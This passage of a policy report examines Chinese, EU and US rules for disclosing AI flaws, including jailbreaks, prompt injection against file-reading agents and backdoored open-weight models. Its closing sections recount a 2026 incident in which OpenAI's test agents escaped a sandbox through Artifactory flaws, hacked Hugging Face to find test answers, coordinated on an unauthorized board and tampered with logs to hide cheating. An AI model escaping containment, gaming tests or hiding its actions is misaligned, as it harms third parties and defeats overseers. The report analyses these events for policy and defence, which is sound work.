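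### Whether a jailbreak is a security vulnerability

The RMSV does not define a vulnerability. A Chinese national standard from 2020 describes one as a defect or weak point in a network product or service, arising in design, configuration or use, that someone might exploit. That definition is broad enough to include a model's tendency to follow a cleverly worded request. But the standard also refers to damage to the security of the product or service, and an ordinary jailbreak may cause none. The CVE definition raises the same difficulty.

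China has separate rules for what a chatbot produces. Under the Cyberspace Administration's 2023 measures on generative AI, a company that finds its public service producing illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also act against users who use the service for illegal activities. The measures cover incitement to terrorism, obscene material and political content such as calls to overthrow the state. If a user gets a chatbot to write a banned political pamphlet by asking for a scene from a novel, the developer may have to report the pamphlet as illegal content, whether or not the method counts as a vulnerability.

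Official practice gives mixed evidence on whether providers must report bad model outputs as vulnerabilities. In 2025, CNCERT organised a public test of AI models under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance. The 559 testers examined 15 models and applications from ten Chinese companies and found 281 vulnerabilities, of which 177, or 63 per cent, were specific to large models. The categories included prompt injection, leaks of information and improper output, so the organisers were willing to call some bad outputs vulnerabilities. But they had invited the testers and set the categories themselves, and the labels used in a voluntary exercise do not determine what a provider must report to MIIT.

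TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), guidance from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, also mixes the two ideas. It describes attackers who exploit a model's "defects" and "vulnerabilities" to get past its safeguards and make it produce illegal information. The same passage covers tampering with weights and planting backdoors. The committee treats all of these as security risks in the model itself, whereas NVIDIA attributes most such problems to the application. However, the framework is not a law, and "risk" is a broader category than a reportable vulnerability.

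It also recognises that developers cannot fix every copy of an open-source model. The RMSV's rule against publishing a flaw before it is fixed fits such models badly. Offering a safer version may be enough to allow publication, but if the rule requires the fix to reach every copy, nobody could ever lawfully publish the flaw.

Chinese academics publish jailbreaks. Researchers at Nanjing University and Fudan University, for example, have published methods that worked on several well-known models, along with the code. A strict official could object that they had published attack tools or shown undisclosed vulnerabilities to foreigners. There appears to be no publicly known case of China punishing anyone for a jailbreak paper.

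The academics may be safe because officials don't consider jailbreaks to be vulnerabilities. Officials may also tolerate the papers because they help developers improve their models, or because many of the papers are about American models. Code for testing a model's safeguards also isn't necessarily a tool made "specifically" for endangering cybersecurity. The state supports some publication of this kind. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a series of safety tests from the academy that built CAIVD. The academy has published findings about Chinese models and works with an industry alliance to involve their developers.

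Prompt injections that steal data probably count as vulnerabilities under the RMSV, as do backdoors that produce insecure code. Ordinary jailbreaks seem to fit the content rules better. I am less sure of this for a jailbreak that reliably helps with cyberattacks, since the 2025 test shows that officials can choose to classify a dangerous output as a security flaw.

### When a flaw leads to an incident

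Since 1 November 2025, separate rules from the Cyberspace Administration have required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents. Most operators have four hours to report, while operators of critical infrastructure have one. The duty covers incidents officially rated "relatively major" or higher. An incident can reach that level by exposing the personal data of more than a million people or causing direct losses above 5 million yuan.

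The two deadlines can apply to the same flaw. A company that learns at 9 a.m. that attackers have used its agent to steal two million customers' records may have until 1 p.m. to report the incident and two days to report the vulnerability to MIIT. The incident report should include what the company knows about the attack and the weakness it exploited. If a researcher has only shown that such a theft is possible, the four-hour rule does not apply.

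Some incidents involving AI have no outside attacker. TC260 mentions reports of models that broke out of a test environment and entered real systems to improve their scores. If a model did this in China and caused enough damage, the operator whose systems it entered would probably have to report the incident. The model's developer might also have to tell MIIT about the weakness in the test environment, but only if that weakness was in a product the developer supplied.

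### Applying the rules to the three cases

Suppose the researcher in Case 1, the shared jailbreak, works in Shanghai, and one of the three chatbots is Chinese and the other two are American. The researcher has no duty to tell the government. They may tell each developer, including the American ones, about its own chatbot. But if the jailbreak counts as a vulnerability, they should not tell an American company that the Chinese chatbot has it too. It would be safer to send each company a separate report that does not mention the others.

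That precaution is imperfect because the same words work on all three chatbots, so an American company could try them on the Chinese one. The researcher can still argue that each report concerns only the recipient's own product, which the RMSV allows.

Reporting to CERT/CC is a bigger problem. CERT/CC could coordinate all three developers, but it is a foreign organisation that does not make any of the chatbots. Selecting it as a recipient in FLARE-AI, the common reporting form, could therefore break the rule, even though the same rule would allow the researcher to email OpenAI. The researcher could ask CNCERT for help, but CNCERT may not have CERT/CC's contacts at the American companies.

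The Chinese developer must decide whether the jailbreak is a vulnerability or a content problem. If it produces illegal content, the 2023 measures require the developer to correct the model and report to the authorities. Because the jailbreak may also count as a vulnerability, it would be sensible to tell MIIT within two days as well.

If a Chinese company sells the agent in Case 2 as installed software and receives the finder's email at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, it should report to MIIT by 9 a.m. on Wednesday. It might argue that it didn't "learn" of the vulnerability until its engineers had reproduced the attack. The RMSV does not clearly settle this, and confirming an attack that works only some of the time could take days. The cautious choice is to report what the finder demonstrated, state that verification is continuing and add the success rate later.

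If the flaw is in the model, the agent's seller must tell the model's developer immediately. This duty is already in force, and a similar European one begins in December 2027. Like the European duty, it might not cover a flaw in how the seller connected the model to users' files. The seller also needs to warn users if they have to install an update or turn off access to their files.

If the company offers the agent only through a browser, it still has to stop the leak promptly, but the two-day duty is less certain to apply. The finder may not publish details while the company is running the vulnerable service, even to warn its customers. The ministries' early-warning procedure applies to products that have no fix yet and is not an exception to this ban.

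In Case 3, a small Chinese company finds a backdoor in an open-weight model. If the company uses the model only internally, it is at most a network operator. It has to protect its own systems, most simply by no longer using the model. The RMSV encourages it to tell the developer and the government but does not require it to tell either.

If the company sells a coding tool built on the model, it becomes a provider and must tell the model's developer immediately and report to MIIT within two days. The RMSV has no exception for a supplier that may have planted the backdoor. A company that suspects this should explain why in its report to MIIT and ask what to send the developer.

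The company can warn its own customers, because providers must tell users about risks that need action. Warning everyone else who downloaded the model is harder. Posting publicly before the developer has offered a fix could break the rules on publication. If a foreign website hosts the model, telling that website may break the ban on giving undisclosed vulnerabilities to foreigners, unless the website counts as the model's provider. The lawful way to reach those other users is to ask MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security to publish a warning, but the RMSV sets no deadline for their decision.

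## What China's rule has done to software flaw reporting

Almost all the evidence on how China's two-day rule works in practice comes from ordinary software, because the rule has applied since September 2021 but CAIVD, the database for AI flaws, is less than a year old. Critics say the rule discourages Chinese researchers from telling foreign companies about flaws and supplies China's state hackers with unfixed ones. The evidence for the first claim is weak. On the second, documents show that an intelligence agency has a way to get the reports, but nobody appears to have publicly traced an attack to one of them.

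### Whether Chinese researchers stopped telling foreign companies

Foreign software companies depend heavily on Chinese researchers, who found 27 per cent of the flaws reported to Apple, Microsoft and Google's Android between 2017 and 2023, according to War on the Rocks' *From World Champions to State Assets*. In 2022 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, looked for a drop in such reports. Scott and Herr's *Dragon Tails* presents the results.

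Atlantic Council researchers counted how often five companies, when releasing fixes, credited people at Chinese firms with finding the flaws, and compared the numbers before and after the rule. SC Media's *Stats say Chinese researchers are not deterred by China's vulnerability law* reports very little change overall. F5 and VMware credited no Chinese firms before or after the rule. Credits to Chinese firms generally rose at Apple and Red Hat. They fell steeply only at Microsoft, from 59 one month to 11 the next.

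SC Media dates that fall to July 2020, "the month the law was announced", but China announced the rule in July 2021. If 2020 is right, the rule cannot have caused the fall. Even if the fall came in July 2021, it may have come too soon for the rule to explain it. Companies often publish a fix one to three months after the report, so most of the researchers whose names were missing that month would have decided whether to report before the announcement. Scott said that the rule might not be the cause and that it could be too early to see an effect.

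Other accounts of the same study are gloomier. TechRadar's *Microsoft thinks China could be stockpiling cybercrime threats* describes a decline in reports from China and a rise in anonymous ones. One explanation in the study, according to Vumetric, is that Chinese researchers might have started reporting anonymously. If so, the companies still learned of the flaws, but not the names of the researchers who reported them.

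Several other things could have reduced Chinese reports. Yang reported in *China discourages its hackers from foreign competitions so they don't help others* that the government told a Beijing security company at the end of 2017 not to enter foreign hacking contests. Chinese teams had dominated these contests, which pass the winning flaws to the products' makers. American sanctions also contributed. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), the Atlantic Council's second study, summarises the first as finding that reports from Chinese firms on a US trade blacklist fell significantly before China's rule.

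A few individuals can also affect the totals. Lawfare reports that a handful of researchers made an outsized contribution to Google, Microsoft and Apple's bounty programs. The security company Qihoo 360 was by far Microsoft's largest Chinese contributor in 2020, but a team from Cyber Kunlun overtook it between 2021 and 2023, according to War on the Rocks. If one prolific researcher changes jobs or takes a year off, the national figure may fall without any change in the law.

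There is some evidence that reporting from China has declined. One foreign company told Cary and Del Rosso that it was receiving far fewer reports from China, though they do not name the company or give figures. More recent data suggest the opposite. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied public flaw records around April 2026, when Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws. Chinese firms could not use it, so Mosk compared the two groups and checked whether China had become more secretive at the same time. After the launch, Chinese firms published more flaws in their own products, and more independent researchers received credit for flaws in Chinese products. These findings don't measure the effect of the 2021 rule, but they are hard to reconcile with steadily increasing secrecy.

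### Where the reports go

In a 2023 study, Cary and Del Rosso used the text of the regulations and the rules and membership lists of the vulnerability databases to work out who could see a report after it reached MIIT. MIIT has to pass reports to the national response team, CNCERT/CC, which shares information with partner organisations through its database, CNVD, so that they can protect their customers. One partner is the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Another is Beijing Topsec, a military contractor that the study links to the hack of the American insurer Anthem.

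| Claim in the 2023 study | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| MIIT must share reports with CNCERT/CC | The text of the regulations |
| CNCERT/CC's database shares flaws with partners, including a state security office | The database's rules and partner list |
| Those partners can see the reports companies send to MIIT | Inference from the two points above |
| Hackers use the reports in attacks | Inference from access, past conduct and Microsoft's observations |

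The third claim is plausible but less certain than the first two. CNVD's section for industrial control systems published a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020 and only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso think MIIT was not passing flaws to the companies that could fix them, since CNVD would otherwise have published the flaws once fixes came out. But MIIT may also have been giving CNCERT/CC less information than the regulations require, and the signs of rivalry the study finds between the agencies make this more likely. If so, less information reaches the intelligence office by this route than the regulations suggest.

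The Ministry of State Security also has its own source of flaws in CNNVD, the older government database, which it runs. CNNVD's corporate partners must submit a minimum number of flaws each year. A top-tier partner must employ at least 20 researchers and submit at least 35 flaws, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso calculate that 151 companies together supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, based on the membership rules rather than a count of reports received.

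CNNVD had corporate partners years before the two-day rule, so the ministry did not need the rule to learn of flaws. The rule gave it another source, the flaws that companies find in their own products or learn about from outsiders, including through bug bounties. Cary told Duo that the government is "piggybacking on the incentives" companies offer. A company may pay a researcher $10,000 for a flaw and then have to give the state the details for free.

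### Whether state hackers use them

The best evidence that Chinese intelligence has exploited reported flaws predates the rule. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future compared publication dates in CNNVD and the US National Vulnerability Database. CNNVD was usually much faster, taking 13 days on average, compared with 33 for the US database. But some of the most dangerous flaws appeared unusually late, and the analysts concluded that the ministry had probably held them back while its hackers used them. According to Cary and Del Rosso, CNNVD stopped posting monthly reports the month this analysis came out, and the ministry wiped the site's historical data.

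After the rule's first year, Microsoft (2022) reported that hackers based in China were using more zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the maker has a fix. It said the increase "likely reflects" the new reporting requirements, and that these "might enable" the government to stockpile flaws for use as weapons.

Microsoft's examples support this only in part. It found hackers already exploiting a flaw in SolarWinds software in July 2021, before the rule took effect. A flaw in its own Exchange email server was revealed at a Chinese hacking contest that October, and attackers were using it within days, possibly because of the contest rather than the rule. The other three examples, two in Zoho products and one in Confluence, fit the rule's timing better, but Microsoft did not trace any of them to a report sent to MIIT. Microsoft also said the rule makes people report flaws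 to the government before telling the product's maker, but the rule's text does not require that order.

A US government review board examined the Log4j flaw from the Alibaba case and "did not find evidence" that China had used its early knowledge to attack anyone, according to The Record's *Microsoft accuses China of abusing vulnerability disclosure requirements*. This finding is weak reassurance, partly because MIIT said it learned of the flaw late. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a report to Congress by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, says without qualification that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. The claim fits the 2017 findings but does not show that the flaws came through the two-day rule.

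Later counts do not settle whether the rule has helped hackers. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* attributes 12 zero-days to China in 2023, five in 2024 and ten in 2025 up to the time of writing. It suggests that China may be saving its best flaws for a crisis, though it concedes that analysts may be missing some attacks. Microsoft treated a rise in zero-days as a sign that the rule was supplying hackers with flaws, while Recorded Future treats a fall as a possible sign of stockpiling, and the count can't test a theory that both a rise and a fall would support.

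The evidence from the databases is also ambiguous. In *Red Vulns Rising*, Edwards examined flaws in CNVD and CNNVD that have no CVE number. CNVD published fewer of these after the rule, but CNNVD had begun publishing fewer nearly a year earlier, and it published many more in 2025. Edwards suggests that China may be keeping some flaws secret, that clerks may have become better at matching entries to CVE numbers, and that some of the products are rarely used in the West. He expects the explanation to be a mixture of these.

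### Microsoft's limits on early warnings

Microsoft gives security companies advance details of flaws in its products so they can prepare protection for their customers. In July 2025 it restricted this programme for members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) says that at least a dozen Chinese companies were members and used to receive information at least 24 hours before the public. These companies now get a general written description when Microsoft releases the fix, without code that demonstrates the flaw.

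The change followed attacks on Microsoft's SharePoint servers that breached more than 400 agencies and companies, including the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed Chinese state hackers for at least some of the attacks and investigated whether a member of the programme had leaked the flaws. It said there were "multiple working theories" and has not published a conclusion. The Chinese embassy said it was not familiar with the details of the changes or the suspected leaks.

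Even if a Chinese member leaked the flaws, the two-day rule may not have been the reason. The rule requires a product's provider to report flaws, and a Chinese antivirus company does not provide SharePoint. Microsoft had also accused a Chinese member of leaking a Windows flaw in 2012, nine years before the rule. Cary, who welcomed the restrictions, argued more broadly that Chinese members "have to respond to incentives from the government" whatever the rule's text requires. The Alibaba case is some evidence for this. However, the restrictions may make customers of the Chinese security companies wait longer for protection.

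### The case for mandatory reports

The Chinese government said the rule was meant to strengthen cyber defences, according to Bitdefender's *China might be hoarding and deploying undisclosed vulnerabilities, Microsoft says*. Some foreign experts were initially unworried by it. The American security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021) that it "just blocks the cyber-arms trade" and still lets researchers tell foreign companies about flaws in their products.

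Mandatory reports could speed up repairs, since a company finds it harder to ignore a flaw once a regulator knows about it. MIIT's database for mobile apps also has a team that helps companies fix flaws. Cary and Del Rosso, who are generally critical of the system, say that if security companies can see every report, they can start blocking attacks before a fix exists. American security companies usually learn of a flaw only when it gets a CVE number or when someone attacks a customer. Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that Chinese security companies can see the reports.

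It is unclear whether repairs have become faster, because the time Chinese companies take to fix flaws is unknown. The unnamed foreign company reported flaws in its own products to MIIT's database but said it received no reports of flaws that others had found in them. A system designed mainly to speed repairs would surely have passed such reports on. The regulations also give companies two days to inform the government of a flaw but set no fixed deadline for repairing it.

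### How American practice differs

American intelligence agencies also keep some flaws secret. The best-known example is a Windows flaw that the National Security Agency exploited with a tool called EternalBlue. The tool leaked in 2017, and others used it in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, which harmed Microsoft's customers. Information Security Buzz cites these attacks as a warning about hoarding flaws.

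Under the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials weigh public safety against a flaw's value for intelligence or military work. Recorded Future says the process is designed to be transparent and generally favours disclosure. Outsiders can't verify much of this because they can't inspect the flaws the government keeps secret.

The clearest difference between how the American and Chinese governments learn of software flaws is that China compels companies to report theirs. Both governments can also look for flaws themselves or buy them. An American company can find a flaw in its own product, fix it and never tell the government. Cary and Del Rosso cite an average of nine days between report and fix in 2018 and 2019. If a Chinese company worked at that speed and reported a flaw on the second day, MIIT would know about it for about a week before it was fixed. Cary and Del Rosso conclude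 that compulsory reporting gives China "a clear advantage" in getting flaws from the private sector.

American agencies do see some unfixed flaws that other people found. CERT/CC, for instance, may share reports with CISA before publication, but finders submit those reports to CERT/CC voluntarily. Senator Warner's bill would narrow the difference with China for AI by requiring developers to give the National Security Agency access to their most advanced models before release, though the agency would still have to find the flaws itself.

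### What carries over to AI

Much of this evidence probably applies to ordinary code flaws in AI agents. If a Chinese company's agent has a flaw that lets a stranger run commands on a user's computer, the company's report to MIIT describes the same kind of flaw that hackers already look for in email servers. Such a flaw may be even more useful to hackers in an agent, which often has access to its user's files and passwords.

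It is less clear how much a report of prompt injection would help a state hacker. The report can stay useful to attackers while the fix is only partial, but they already know the general method and hardly need a report to try new wordings. A state hacker would gain most from a report that names a widely used agent and shows exactly what it can be tricked into doing.

Most jailbreaks seem much less valuable than software flaws. They don't give access to anyone else's computer, and the developer of a hosted model can often block one quickly. A state agency can also run an open-weight model with the safeguards removed. The two-day rule would mainly bring in reports about models sold in China, which Chinese agencies have the least need to jailbreak. A jailbreak that got hacking help from the strongest American models could be far more valuable, but the rule doesn't cover developers with no business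 in China.

A backdoor in an open-weight model, as in Case 3, is more worrying. Anyone who knows the trigger phrase can use it against every copy still in service, so a report containing the phrase could stay useful to an attacker for years.

AI is also changing how long ordinary flaws last. Mosk found that firms with early access to Mythos more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms. The chance that attackers were already exploiting a flaw when the firm disclosed it fell by about 70 per cent relative to Chinese firms. ChinaTalk's *Does Mythos change cyber risk on Chinese hardware?* argues that attackers can no longer count on a stored flaw still working when they need it. This makes a stockpile less valuable but may make a steady supply of new reports more valuable, because hackers have to replace their stored flaws more often.

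## Handling one flaw under several laws at once

Suppose an American company sells the agent in Case 2, which sends out its user's files when it reads hidden text on a web page. Customers in the United States, the European Union and China install the same software. The company has its European headquarters in Dublin, and a subsidiary in Shanghai supplies the Chinese customers. A researcher in Boston finds the flaw and emails the company at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027. (All times are Dublin times, eight hours behind Shanghai.)

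### From Monday to Friday

Only the Chinese deadline starts on Monday morning. The company's security staff in Shanghai share an inbox with their American colleagues, so the subsidiary learns of the flaw at once and has until 9 a.m. on Wednesday to report it to MIIT. The researcher used only dummy files, so no EU or American deadline applies yet. The company spends the day reproducing the attack and searching its records for real victims.

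At 2 p.m. on Tuesday the company finds that agents belonging to three customers in Germany and one in Texas read similar text on a travel website and sent files to an unknown address. This is reliable evidence of an attack, so the EU's 24-hour and 72-hour periods begin. If the files contained personal data, EU data protection law may require a separate notice to a privacy regulator within 72 hours. China's four-hour rule for serious incidents does not apply to a theft from four customers outside China.

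At 2 p.m. on Thursday the company releases an update that makes the agent ask the user before any file leaves the computer.

| Notice | Deadline | What it must contain | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to MIIT | Wednesday, 9 a.m. | Product, model and version, technical characteristics, possible harm and reach | MIIT, CNCERT, the national centre for security notices, and possibly CNCERT's partners |
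| EU early warning | Wednesday, 2 p.m. | That someone has exploited the flaw | The Irish response team, ENISA, and normally the teams in every EU country where the agent is on sale |
| EU fuller notification | Friday, 2 p.m. | General nature of the flaw and attack, and protective steps | The same EU bodies |
| EU final report | 18 March | Severity, impact, remedy and any information about the attacker | The same EU bodies |
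| American state breach notice | Varies, and only if the stolen data are covered | The breach and the data involved | The people affected and, in some states, officials |

MIIT receives the technical characteristics 29 hours before users can install the update, and 53 hours before the EU requires even a general description. The company should warn affected users on Tuesday, when they can still protect themselves by turning off the agent's access to files.

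No general American law stops the researcher from publishing on Monday, although a bounty programme's terms might. After Tuesday there is a good case for warning the public immediately, because at least one attacker already has the method. The warning should leave out the hidden text. A full account can follow Thursday's update, preferably after customers have had time to install it. If the researcher had also reported the flaw to CERT/CC on Monday, CERT/CC would by default publish on 15 April, or sooner because of the attack.

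### Changing one fact at a time

If no attack has occurred, the EU deadlines do not apply, but the Chinese one still does. MIIT may then be the only government body that knows about the flaw, unless the company or the researcher voluntarily reports it elsewhere. The researcher also has less reason to publish before the update, since a warning could prompt attackers to exploit the flaw.

If the researcher is in China, the company's deadlines stay the same, but the researcher is not allowed to report the unpublished flaw to CERT/CC or issue a public warning on Tuesday. They can probably publish after Thursday's update, if a partial safeguard counts as a fix.

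Now suppose the flaw is in a free, open-source component that fetches web pages for many companies' agents. The Shanghai subsidiary must also tell the component's maintainers immediately. The company still has to file its EU reports, though other sellers may have nothing to report unless attackers exploit their products too.

The maintainers also face a timing problem, because they usually publish every change to their code. Anyone who reads the fix may be able to work out the flaw and attack agents whose sellers have not yet updated them. CERT/CC could warn those sellers in advance. The American headquarters should contact CERT/CC, since the Chinese ban on telling foreigners applies to the Shanghai staff.

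### American export rules and the report to MIIT

The subsidiary's report gives a Chinese ministry information about a security flaw, and American export law limits what companies may send to Chinese government bodies. According to *US-China Tech* (2022), a briefing by the law firm Linklaters, a company needs an American licence before it can disclose a vulnerability to any body associated with the Chinese government, yet China requires the report within two days. The company risks criminal prosecution if it breaks the American rules and fines if it breaks the Chinese ones.

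The conflict between export controls and vulnerability disclosure is narrower than it may seem. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, agreed to control tools for "intrusion software". The US Commerce Department proposed its own version in 2015 and received almost 300 comments, many warning that it could cripple legitimate security research. According to the department's account in the Federal Register (2022), the United States then went back to the group and negotiated an exclusion for vulnerability disclosure and incident response. The American rules took effect in March 2022 with that exclusion.

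The export rules control tools specially designed to generate, deliver or remotely control intrusion software, and the know-how for developing it. Exporters can send these items to most places under a general permission called License Exception ACE. According to eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, the permission does not cover government bodies in a group of countries that includes China, even for vulnerability disclosure. Linklaters' reading seems to come from this restriction. But a note beneath the restriction refers to the exclusion for know-how shared for vulnerability disclosure, which is not controlled and so doesn't need the permission. According to Law360 (2022), the exclusion depends on the item and not on who receives it, so it can cover a report to a government.

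BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022), guidance from the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, helps to sort what the company might send to MIIT:

- A written description of the flaw normally needs no licence if the company sends it for vulnerability disclosure.
- Attack code is not a controlled "cybersecurity item" by itself, though arms export rules may cover military versions.
- A tool for generating attacks or controlling hijacked computers would normally need a licence.
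- Published information is outside the rules.

Other export controls, such as those on blacklisted companies, still apply.

For Case 2, MIIT asks for a description of the flaw, not an attack tool. It is also doubtful that a sentence hidden on a web page is "software". The company can therefore usually obey both countries' rules by describing the flaw in words and leaving out any program that automates the attack.

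What counts as vulnerability disclosure remains somewhat uncertain. BIS associates the term with recipients "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation". MIIT can claim that role because it collects reports and presses companies to fix flaws. An American official could object that reports sent to MIIT may also reach an intelligence agency. Sending more detail than the fix required would strengthen that objection, so a short report is safer under American law as well.

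A multinational also has to consider each transfer separately. ACE treats subsidiaries of American companies favourably, so the headquarters can generally share even a controlled tool with its Shanghai office, but ACE does not allow that office to pass the tool to MIIT.

The rules affect conversations with outside researchers too. One company told the Commerce Department that checking bug bounty hunters for government links would discourage collaboration. The department replied that exporters would sometimes have to check, but that the requirement was narrow. The department's definition of a government user includes government-run research institutions, so sending an attack tool to someone at a Chinese state laboratory may require a licence. Discussing how to fix a flaw that person reported is much less likely to require one.

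The text of ACE in force on 6 August 2026 still dated from May 2022. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend two Anthropic models after the government concluded that someone had found a jailbreak. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and no reason for a recall. *Policy Pulse*, a newsletter on disclosure policy, reports that two weeks later the department let about 100 American organisations use one of the models, Mythos 5, but kept the other, Fable 5, blocked. *Policy Pulse* (2026) criticised the lack of a published technical threshold. A later version, Fable 5.2, is now public. The episode did not change the rules on reporting flaws, but it gives developers a new reason to worry about how officials will react to a jailbreak report.

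### Separate products, separate teams or simultaneous notice

Even if the export rules allow the report, a company may not want MIIT to have the details before users are safe. It could sell a separate product in China, with different code and a different model, so that a flaw in one would not automatically be a flaw in the other. It would then have to pay for two sets of engineers, tests and updates. Separate products also offer little protection against prompt injection, because the same hidden text may work on both models. Once the company confirms that it does, the Chinese deadline applies anyway.

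Keeping the teams separate costs less. The American headquarters could receive all reports and tell the Shanghai office only when an update was ready. Linklaters says the Chinese rules cover foreign companies' subsidiaries but do not seem to reach companies registered abroad, which gives this arrangement some legal support. MIIT might still see it as a way to evade the law. Chinese customers would get their warning later, and engineers in Shanghai could not help with the repair. The arrangement would also fail whenever a customer or researcher reported a flaw directly to the Shanghai office.

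With simultaneous notice, the company would send its reports to MIIT and the European authorities on Wednesday morning and voluntarily tell CISA at the same time. No government would learn of the flaw long before the others, though telling more recipients would increase the risk of a leak. If there had been no attack, the company would be telling the American and European authorities about an unfixed flaw that the law did not require it to report to them.

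For Case 2, simultaneous notice seems best, combined with an emergency safeguard before the Chinese deadline. The company could turn off automatic file transfers on Tuesday and restore them with Thursday's update. Customers would lose the feature for two days, but the details sent to MIIT would be much less useful to an attacker.

### The three cases compared

| Case | United States | European Union | China | Bounty |
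|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared jailbreak | No duty to report the jailbreak | No duty for a demonstration, and probably none under the CRA for ordinary misuse | Probably no two-day duty, but content rules may require a report | Usually none, though a universal biology jailbreak can earn $50,000 |
| 2. Agent that leaks files | No general duty for the flaw, but stolen personal data may require notices | Early warning within 24 hours of learning of an attack, if the agent is installed software | Report within two days of learning of the flaw, if the agent is installed software | Likely, from $250 at OpenAI and up to $15,000 at Google |
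| 3. Backdoored open-weight model | No duty for the company that finds it | No CRA duty if the finder only uses the model internally. A seller probably has 24 hours after learning of an attack on its tool | No duty to report if the finder only uses the model internally. A seller has two days | Only if the model's developer or another programme covers it |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A serious break-in happened in July 2026 with no outside attacker. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards and given the models' agents no direct internet access. The agents could download software packages only through Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own systems.

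The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet. OpenAI says in its technical report that they then used login credentials that other people had left exposed online, and flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to take over parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They were looking for answers to the test on the site, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Mission Local (2026), about 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had made without permission, and 700 joined the attack.

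The companies disclosed the event in stages:

- On 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog about one Artifactory flaw, a day after finding that someone had gained administrator-level control of its installation. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and on 8 July agents began exploiting a different flaw.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) told the public that an AI agent system had broken in. Hugging Face had informed law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible.
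- On 20 July, OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests and told Hugging Face.
- On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly accepted that its models were responsible. A week later it named Artifactory and said that the agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four services during the incident.

Hugging Face also published a 23-page account, to which OpenAI contributed (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's technical report followed in August. By the end of that month, the research groups METR and Redwood Research had published their own findings. One was that agents had tried to tamper with logs so that the test would accept their cheating (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

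OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog through ordinary coordinated disclosure, and helped JFrog reproduce them and check the fixes. One flaw received the number CVE-2026-66384. American law did not require OpenAI to tell JFrog. The first report alone could not have prevented the break-in, because the agents switched to another flaw. Keeping the tests stopped after 5 July would have been a more direct precaution.

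The EU's rules on exploited vulnerabilities did not apply until September. If the same thing happened now, JFrog might have to report the Artifactory flaws, because customers install Artifactory on their own systems. But the law requires a "malicious actor". OpenAI was running the agents itself, although it had not permitted them to break out, and there is no sign that any person intended the attack. JFrog would therefore probably have no duty to report once it knew the full story. But a manufacturer has only 24 hours to send its first warning, and Hugging Face still did not know who was responsible when it went public. A manufacturer in that position would be prudent to report the attack as malicious and correct the report later.

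China's two-day rule applies regardless of an attacker's intentions. If JFrog supplied Artifactory through a Chinese subsidiary that learned of the first flaw on 6 July, the subsidiary would have had to report it by 8 July. The rule would not have applied to OpenAI or Hugging Face unless they were providing the affected products in China.

None of these vulnerability duties clearly covers the most worrying flaw, the agents' willingness to attack another company for a better score. Fixing Artifactory would not change that behaviour. Incident rules fit it better, but California's did not require a report either. Mission Local reports that a state emergency official told lawmakers the event "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been injured, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI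 was running.

That exclusion might not apply, because it covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. The agents' tampering with logs was arguably deception that the test was not designed to elicit. But the state would also have to show that the deception revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

In Europe, the code of practice that OpenAI signed gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face, was already on sale, so the EU's AI Office could argue that a report was due by 25 July. OpenAI could reply that an unreleased research model did most of the hacking, and that customers could not buy the version of GPT-5.6 used in the test. KQED reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had contacted law enforcement and other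 government authorities, but does not name the authorities.

Hugging Face may have had separate duties as the victim, under the EU's NIS2 rules or American breach laws, depending on its size, where it operates and whose data the agents took. On 16 July it was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. The commercial AI models its investigators had counted on refused to analyse the attack commands, so the team ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers. A company that could face a 24-hour deadline should test such a model in advance.

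OpenAI disclosed far more than California's law required, but it controlled much of what outsiders could examine. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated or responded to the incident. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI says it notified affected organisations, published a detailed report and commissioned an independent one.

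At least one earlier incident became public only in September. Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took over a German programmers' wiki in May and June and posted more than 10,000 messages. China's Ministry of State Security complained that the companies involved noticed the activity within weeks but did not promptly warn the public. An earlier warning could have helped other websites watch for the same behaviour, though the ministry has its own interest in learning about American AI failures. In August, OpenAI itself had asked California to strengthen its incident law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

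## Sharing AI flaw information between companies and governments

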